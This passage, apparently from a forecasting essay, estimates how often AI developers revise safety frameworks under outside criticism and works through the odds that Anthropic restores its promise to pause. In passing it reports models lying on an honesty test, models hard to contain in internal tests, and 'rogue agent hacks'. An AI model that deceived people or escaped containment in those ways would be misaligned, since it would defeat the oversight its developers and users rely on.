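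Anthropic's public position has since moved further towards its critics. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, connects the essay with the Democrats' coming control of Congress. On 7 December, Amodei promised to support mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to what employees have, and waiting periods to slow AI systems' self-improvement. He also said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026).

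The backlash probably explains the October promise, but it isn't clear how much it explains the later statements. Amodei had already written about slowing AI development before the leak, and the November elections had made strong legislation more likely. He denied that Anthropic had changed its position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him as saying that he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the language overriding state law was too broad.

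No rewritten draft appears to have become public by early December, so this doesn't yet count as a concession. A bill also doesn't bind Anthropic the way a safety framework does, although it is part of the company's wider safety strategy.

### Complaints that got an explanation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public site called Watchtower that tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the group's records. These cases show what developers tend to say when outsiders catch a possible violation, but not how often developers keep their commitments, because the group looks for failures.

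In August 2025, xAI adopted an unusually precise rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

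OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI's own report conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. The company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded the wording was clear. Six months later, OpenAI announced stronger protections against misalignment that were close to what critics had wanted, but the announcement followed the Hugging Face breach.

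On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had run more safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

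In all of these cases, the developer wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Critics could object, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release. This makes reinterpreting a commitment an attractive alternative to revising it, because the commitment stays in the framework and the change doesn't appear in a count of revisions.

A developer can also leave a criticised clause unchanged. OpenAI's 2025 framework included a clause on matching less careful competitors. Critics objected that this clause could help start a race to the bottom, but OpenAI had not replaced that version of the framework by September 2026.

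Demands addressed to the whole industry are even easier to ignore. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI developer to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers agreed. Strictly, the letter doesn't count as a criticism episode because it didn't name a specific company, which is also partly why no company had to answer it.

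Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a developer gave way to a critic. Gallagher objected that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for California's new law defined levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. Anthropic has withdrawn the early versions, so readers can't check whether any revision answered the complaint.

### Changes that critics may not have caused

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question "appears harmless". All users will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

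OpenAI had been under pressure over teenagers' safety for more than a year. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and it introduced parental controls the following month. But no specific demand is known to have prompted the October rules, so they shouldn't count as a concession. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027, which may let outsiders check whether it has carried out the rules.

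Meta also moved toward what some critics wanted on open release, but only after a long delay. Critics worried that once Meta published a model's weights, it could never recall them. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of Meta's first Llama model and asked how the company had assessed the risks. Meta released Llama 2 openly the next month. Zuckerberg published a long defence of open models in July 2024, then wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. By then the company was spending heavily to catch up with its competitors and had commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself.

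OpenAI wasn't responding to criticism when it removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, though the removal has been widely criticised. In earlier filings, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, it said only that it aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The change may mean less than it seems to, because OpenAI had used similar wording in its charter since 2018. Critics noticed the change only after it was made, as they did with most of the changes to safety frameworks.

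### What the concessions have in common

| Episode | Who had leverage | Time to respond | Outcome | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Employees | About two months | Concession | Google withdrew the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, 2024 | Current and former employees | Six days | Concession | No known reversal |
| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2025 | Two attorneys general | About four months | Partial concession | Still in force |
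| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Employees and customers | Three days | Partial concession | Outsiders can't check |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Safety advocates with allies in Congress | Four days | Promise to revise one part | No new text apparent |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | The US government | Two days after the ultimatum | Refusal, after earlier partial concessions | Anthropic has kept both limits |

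None of the concessions required a developer to delay a model or stop training one. Most changed a clause, a contract or a plan that a few people could rewrite quickly. Keeping the nonprofit in control was the biggest concession, because investors had expected a simpler company, and it took the longest time and the strongest legal pressure.

The successful complaints were also easy to explain. Newspaper readers can see what is wrong with threatening to take back former employees' shares, but far fewer people can judge whether a "High" rating for cybersecurity triggers a requirement about misalignment. This fits the research on boycotts, in which media coverage made concessions more likely.

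Leaks played a large part. Google's employees, Vox and *Politico* all exposed something a company had not meant to publicise, which fits the theory that managers give way when outsiders learn what insiders already knew. But Altman said he hadn't known the details of the share clause, and Amodei said the same about the draft bill. Whether or not those accounts were complete, they let both men correct a mistake without defending a decision of their own. Altman's reversal on the Pentagon contract is a counterexample, since he had personally defended that deal only days earlier.

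The Pentagon dispute is the clearest exception to the pattern. Hegseth made a simple, specific demand, attracted enormous attention, and could do more damage to Anthropic than any campaigner. Judging by the other cases, he should have won completely, and a forecaster who looked only at the critics' power would have expected him to, but Anthropic held out. It may have done so because its employees and customers cared about the same two limits, so conceding would have angered the groups that forced concessions from Google and OpenAI. Or its leaders may simply have believed that the limits were right.

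## Do the corporate base rates fit AI developers, and how would one forecast the next revision?

AI developers gave critics at least part of what they wanted in six of fifteen documented episodes since 2018, or 40%. The rate for the boycotts in King's sample was about 25%. With so few AI cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a forecaster can start from the boycott rate and raise it slightly. The forecast for a specific and burdensome demand is much lower. For example, the chance that by the end of 2027 Anthropic restores its general promise to pause is probably about 4%.

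### Fifteen episodes

The table gives each episode one of the five outcomes, using a twelve-month window. "So far" means that the window is still open in December 2026. The last three columns are yes-or-no judgments:

- **Coverage:** general news outlets followed the dispute.
- **Leverage:** the critics included, or had support from, staff, customers or officials the developer depended on.
- **Cheap:** the developer could have met the whole demand without delaying a model, rebuilding its security or risking much of its business.

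| Developer and date | What the critics wanted | Outcome | Coverage | Leverage | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Project Maven and a promise not to build technology for war | Concession | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Release of former staff from promises not to criticise it | Concession | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continued control by the nonprofit | Partial concession | Yes | Yes | No |
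| OpenAI, April 2025 | No loosening of safeguards to match careless rivals | No change | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A required level of assurance for its safeguards | No change | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security against a wider range of insiders | No change | No | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Application of its honesty limit to a coding model | No change | No | No | No |
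| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | No change so far | No | No | No |
| Google, February 2026 | New published evaluations of Deep Think | No change so far | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removal of its last two military limits | No change so far | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Return of its promise to pause | Symbolic response so far | Yes | No | No |
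| OpenAI, February 2026 | Firmer limits in its Pentagon contract | Partial concession | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Wider outside review of its risk reports | Partial concession | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Stronger terms in its draft bill | No change so far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | An end to using AI to build more capable AI | Partial concession | Yes | Yes | No |

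The list leaves out the 2023 open letter because it called on all AI developers to pause and so fits no single row. It also leaves out OpenAI's October 2026 rules on violence, which weren't a response to any known demand, and the letter in which two senators asked Meta questions but didn't demand a change.

The November episode concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on the practice. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

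On 30 November, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic called this waiting period "an experiment". Häggström (2026) quotes the wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and rejects the waiting period as hopelessly inadequate.

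Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable to the idea. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A small step in the direction critics asked for is a partial concession, but the protest may not have caused it, because Amodei had been calling for slower development since September.

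This is one of the two most doubtful codes in the table, because Anthropic announced the waiting period in an essay and hasn't yet written it into its policy. The other is the outside review, because GovAI had criticised the old conditions but hadn't proposed the change Anthropic made. If both episodes counted as "no change", the rate would be 4 in 15, or 27%, almost the same as for boycotts.

Open cases could instead raise the rate. Five of the nine demands that have failed so far are less than a year old. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and Anthropic has promised to revise part of its bill. If both revisions arrive in time and contain the text critics wanted, the rate will rise to 8 in 15, or 53%.

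No developer in the table revised its strategy in the direction its critics opposed, partly because critics often learn that a commitment is weak only when the developer drops it. When Google withdrew its weapons pledge and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, there was no new public demand to keep them, so neither withdrawal appears as a response to criticism.

### How the rate compares with 25%

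The Wilson interval for 6 in 15 runs from 20% to 64%, so it includes the boycott rate. If the true rate for AI developers were 25%, fifteen demands would still produce six or more concessions about 15% of the time. The boycott rate and the 6 in 15 both include partial concessions. Only two of the fifteen demands (13%) won a full concession.

Both the table and King's newspaper sample over-represent famous disputes, so 40% and 25% are reasonably comparable. Neither is a fair estimate for a demand that hardly anybody notices.

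If there were three unrecorded episodes for every recorded one, and all the unrecorded ones failed, the rate would fall to 6 in 60, or 10%. If 5% of the unrecorded episodes succeeded, it would be 14%. If there were only one unrecorded episode for every recorded one, and none succeeded, it would be 20%.

Three is a guess and may be far too low. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks 780 scores, many of them low. If every low score counted as a demand for improvement, that one study would contain hundreds of demands, and developers have acted on few of them. But critics who give a low score don't always expect the company to respond, so counting every low score would exaggerate how often developers ignore their critics.

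### Do the usual predictors sort the cases?

Research on other companies suggests several things that should make a concession more likely. Three of them can be read off the table:

| Predictor | Conceded when present | Conceded when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Wide news coverage | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Critics with leverage | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| A cheap demand | 4 of 7 | 2 of 8 |

**Leverage** sorts the cases best. If it made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But anyone coding these episodes today already knows how they ended and may be tempted to see leverage wherever critics won. The protest against Anthropic is a borderline case, since the protesters had little power over the company. Recoding it from yes to no would make the split 4 of 6 against 2 of 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

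**Coverage** is almost as good a predictor, but it can't be separated from leverage in these cases because the two codes agree in fourteen of the fifteen episodes. The exception is Anthropic's promise to pause. It got plenty of coverage, but its defenders had little leverage over the company, and Anthropic didn't restore it. That fits the view that coverage isn't enough without leverage, but it is only one case.

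The difference by **cost** is in the expected direction but small. Anthropic could easily have rewritten its draft bill, and OpenAI its clause on careless rivals, but neither has. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the OpenAI clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI would have lost nothing that day by removing the clause, but might have lost a lot if a rival had later released a dangerous system. A demand can therefore seem less burdensome to critics than to the company.

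**Founder control** doesn't separate the episodes in which companies conceded from those in which they didn't. Founders appear to have controlled the votes in four episodes (Google's two, xAI's one, and Anthropic's in November 2026). The companies conceded in two of those four and in four of the other eleven.

**Personal authorship** is hard to measure because outsiders seldom know who wrote a policy. Altman personally defended OpenAI's Pentagon contract but amended it within days, while Amodei personally defended Anthropic's military limits and kept them. Two clear cases with opposite results can't support a rule.

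**A recent loss of reputation** mattered in the boycotts King studied, but there is no similar yearly ranking of AI developers' reputations. In several of these episodes the dispute itself damaged the developer's reputation, so a coder couldn't tell an earlier loss of reputation from the criticism that followed.

**Competition** seems to both discourage and encourage concessions. It makes a demand to withhold a model harder to meet, as in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to amend its Pentagon contract, because customers could switch to Claude. Rivals can also make a concession easier by moving at the same time. In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic made its concessions on the pace of development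 after that.

Fifteen episodes are too few to test these predictors. If a predictor raised the concession rate from 20% to 45%, which would be a large effect, a study would need about 54 episodes with the predictor and 54 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The episodes also aren't independent. Anthropic and OpenAI account for twelve of them, and three began in the same week of February 2026. A forecaster can use leverage and cost to adjust an estimate up or down, but has no good basis for giving each predictor a precise weight.

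### From a base rate to a forecast

The first step is to decide how much the boycotts should count. A Beta distribution can represent both a best guess about the concession rate $p$ and the weight behind it. The density of Beta($a$, $b$) is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Beta(5, 15) therefore has a mean of 25% and carries the weight of 20 cases, five of them concessions. It leaves a good deal of room for error, with a 95% range of about 9% to 46%.

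King's 133 boycotts are weighted here as if there were only 20, because a boycott of a carmaker is judged to be only a rough guide to how an AI developer will treat criticism of its safety framework.

The second step is to add the AI cases. If developers conceded in $k$ of $n$ episodes, the distribution becomes Beta($5+k$, $15+n-k$), and its mean is

$$\frac{5+k}{20+n}$$

Counting the boycotts as 5 concessions in 20 cases and adding the 6 concessions in 15 episodes gives 11 in 35, or 31%. The result doesn't depend much on the weight given to the boycotts. It would be 26% if they counted as 133 cases and 37% if they counted as only four.

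31% is a reasonable starting estimate for a demand that has already become a public dispute, but it is too high for a complaint in a specialist newsletter. Adding 45 unrecorded failures lowers the rate to 11 in 80, or 14%, and even that figure is based on boycotts that newspapers chose to report.

Some questions are about time and not about a particular demand. If a developer revises its framework at a rate of $r$ times a year, the chance of at least one revision within $t$ years is

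$$1-e^{-rt}$$

At Anthropic's past rate of 2.7 revisions a year, the chance of at least one new version between 5 December 2026 and the end of 2027 (about 1.07 years) is 94%. At its past rate of 0.7 whole-number versions a year, the chance of a version 4.0 in that period is 53%.

The last step is to adjust the base rate for what is known about the case. OpenAI's past rate of 0.4 revisions a year implies only a 35% chance of a new Preparedness Framework by the end of 2027. But OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework to match its new safeguards. Information this specific and this good should outweigh the base rate, so a forecast of about 85% is more sensible. It isn't higher because companies do miss their own deadlines and OpenAI could put the new rules in a separate document.

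It is easier to adjust the odds than the probability, because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the evidence is twice as likely when the developer is going to concede as when it isn't, the odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

### An example: will Anthropic restore its promise to pause?

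The question needs a rule that two people who disagree about Anthropic would apply in the same way. This one would work:

*The answer is yes if, on 31 December 2027, the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or a document that replaces it, says that Anthropic will not train or deploy a model whose required safeguards are not ready, whatever its competitors do.*

"May pause" and "would strongly consider pausing" don't count as a return of the promise. Neither does an actual pause, a blog post, or a promise that applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead. A promise with an exception for an extreme emergency could still count, because GovAI found that the 2023 promise had one too. A rule that Anthropic adopts because a law requires it would count if the text is in the policy, because the question is whether the promise returns, regardless of who caused it.

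Here is how far the starting probability depends on the reference class:

| Reference class | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public demands that won something | 11 in 35 | 31% |
| Public demands that AI developers met in full | 2 in 15 | 13% |
| Withdrawn commitments that came back | None in 5.3 years | 10% |
| Commitments tightened in a major revision | 53% × 14% | 7% |
| Demands still unmet after nine months | 13%, reduced for the wait | 3% |

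The 31% rate includes partial concessions, which wouldn't meet the rule. The 13% rate is a closer match, but neither of the two full concessions it counts required a developer to delay a model.

The third class contains four withdrawn commitments: Google's weapons pledge, OpenAI's limits on investors' profits, its commitment to give outside researchers access, and Anthropic's promise to pause. The time since each withdrawal adds up to about 5.3 years, and no developer has reinstated any of them. Counting zero reinstatements as half of one, a common way to avoid an estimate of exactly zero, gives a rate of 0.094 a year and a probability of about 10%.

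The fourth multiplies the chance of a version 4.0 by the share of existing commitments that developers tightened in the revisions Zhu traced. It leaves out smaller revisions, and including them would raise the figure a little. It also counts any tightening as a full restoration, which makes the figure much too high.

The last class takes account of the time that has passed. All six concessions in the table came within about four months of the demand, and Anthropic has now gone nine months without restoring its promise. Suppose that one full concession in five takes longer than nine months. The chance that this is one of the slow ones is then

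$$\frac{0.13\times 0.2}{0.13\times 0.2+0.87}\approx 3\%$$

The three most relevant classes give 3%, 7% and 10%, so 7% is a fair starting point.

### The pressures of late 2026

Anthropic is under more pressure to slow down than when it withdrew the promise, and much of that pressure comes from people with leverage. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills also reports that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

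Staff pressure helped win concessions from Google in 2018 and from OpenAI in 2024 and 2026. In each of those disputes employees wanted one identifiable thing, but in this case they disagree about what they want. One option under discussion, keeping the strongest models for internal use, would not restore the old promise, which covered training as well as release. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down "even when it costs us".

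Anthropic has slowed down twice in 2026 without having promised to. After two incidents reported in late July, it paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Johnson reports that Amodei said he might extend the November delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

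These actions make it more believable that Anthropic would pause in an emergency. They may also make a formal promise less likely, because the company gets credit for slowing down while staying free to stop doing so.

OpenAI's behaviour weakens one of Anthropic's arguments against pausing alone, because a rival that holds back a model isn't simply racing ahead. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But that decision applied to one model, and OpenAI released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mills also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with Altman's public support. Anthropic says it wants limits that apply to everyone.

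Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal AI law more likely, although a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Such a law might do more than the old promise did, but the answer to this question could still be no, because Anthropic could comply through a separate document, as it did with California's requirements.

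The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's own reasoning. In June 2026 it argued that one company could not manage the risk alone (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*). Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can keep the risks acceptable. A company that believes this has little reason to promise to stop regardless of what others do.

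Beliefs can change, though. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced only in the previous few months that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. A forecaster in the spring would probably not have predicted that essay.

A starting probability of 7% is equivalent to odds of 0.075. Anthropic has published detailed reasons for rejecting this exact promise, which might multiply the odds by 0.4. The new pressure from staff, critics and Congress might multiply them by 1.5. That gives odds of 0.045, or a probability of about 4%. Both multipliers are judgments, and a reasonable person could arrive at anything from 2% to 8%.

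EconoTimes reported that Anthropic planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Its publication will be the first good occasion to update the forecast. If the framework includes any rule that stops Anthropic's own training regardless of what its competitors do, the probability should rise to perhaps 25%. If it covers only what governments should do, the 4% estimate is a little too high.

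A small change to the question affects the forecast much more. If the question is whether Anthropic will write any new waiting period or delay into its Responsible Scaling Policy by the end of 2027, a probability of around 60% seems reasonable. Anthropic will almost certainly publish a new version by then, and Amodei says the company hopes to formalise the steps it announced in November. Readers who want to know whether Anthropic will become more cautious should care more about this question than about whether the old promise returns.

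### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have asked about developers' policies since at least 2023, though the questions are scattered and few have published scores. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

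On the forecasting site Metaculus, 25 people predicted whether OpenAI's nonprofit would change its mission statement. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows that the crowd scored 97.9 on whether this would happen before 2024, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores zero and certainty in the right answer scores 100. But the statement didn't change by then, and almost any forecaster would have scored well, because most would give an unusual event a low chance of happening soon.

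The same crowd put the chance of a change before 2025 at 7% and before 2026 at 28.3%. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 then left the word "safely" out of the company's mission. If that counts as a change before 2026, the 28.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.51, which is poor. If it doesn't, because OpenAI had long used similar wording in its charter, the score is a much better 0.08.

Anthropic's safety levels caused a similar problem. In April 2025, traders on the market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* put the chance of such an announcement by the end of the year at 72%. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. But the market required a clear statement that the system itself was ASL-3, and it stayed open while traders considered whether activating the protections was enough. The 72% forecast would score 0.08 if the market resolved yes and 0.52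 if it resolved no.

The closest precedent for the worked example is a market from October 2023, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling*. Participants forecast whether the commitments then in force would lead to a pause of at least a month. One put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. Another asked how the market would resolve if Anthropic changed its security commitments and dropped the current ones. Anthropic later did both, narrowing the insider protections in 2025 and withdrawing the general promise in 2026. Anyone forecasting whether a company will keep a rule should always state how the forecast resolves if the company rewrites the rule.

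Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* required a pause of any length, for safety reasons, in all training above a certain size, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Anthropic's first known pause came about seven months after that deadline and covered only some of its training. People could therefore have correctly answered no and still been surprised by the pause in 2026.

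Other forecasting questions show how much developers differ. *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) covered whether three developers would do so before 2025. The answer was yes for OpenAI and no for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A single base rate for all three would hide this difference, but one question is too little data to estimate a separate rate for each.

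Written predictions are harder to score. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard responsible scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Nineteen months later Anthropic dropped the central promise of its policy. Hermle and Leicht deserve credit for expecting this and for explaining that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate costly commitments. But they gave no date or probability in that passage, and Anthropic kept much of the rest of its policy, so their prediction can't be given a Brier score.

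Nobody appears to have built a larger set of forecasting questions about AI developers' safety policies. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts about AI progress in 2019, and by June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, enough to compare accuracy across topics and time horizons. With a similar set about safety policies, researchers could check whether the method used here does better than a forecaster's unaided opinion. One question isn't enough for that, because the 4% forecast will score 0.002 if Anthropic doesn't restore its promise and 0.92 if it does, and neither score would be much evidence of whether 4% was a good estimate.

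### Are AI developers too unusual for base rates?

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they differ from Toyota or Burger King in ways that seem to matter. Some of their leaders say their own product could cause a catastrophe. Governments treat these companies as strategic assets. The models improve so quickly that a developer may face a decision in 2027 that no company has faced before. A critic of this method could reasonably say that the boycotts are irrelevant to such a decision, and that fifteen AI episodes, mostly from two companies, are too few to base a forecast on instead.

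Much of this objection is right, and it is a good reason to give the boycotts the weight of only 20 cases. But it doesn't show whether a forecaster should raise or lower the estimate. The leaders' fears might make them more responsive to safety critics, while the race between companies and countries might make them less so. Someone who rejects base rates still has to choose a number, and will probably base it on past cases picked because they are memorable, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand or OpenAI's reversal within three days.

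So far, the record of AI developers doesn't look completely different from that of other companies. Developers conceded somewhat more often than boycotted firms, or about as often if the doubtful cases aren't counted as concessions. They gave way mostly to people they depended on, and usually gave less than critics asked for. This could change as the stakes rise, because most of the demands they met were small compared with stopping the training of a model.

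The objection is strongest when the rules change. If Congress gave an agency the power to block training runs, past voluntary concessions would be a poor guide to what developers would do next, and a forecaster should switch to cases of companies responding to regulators. The same would be true if a government took over a developer, or if an accident killed many people. For an ordinary year of essays, leaks, protests and new versions, the base rate is still the better starting point.
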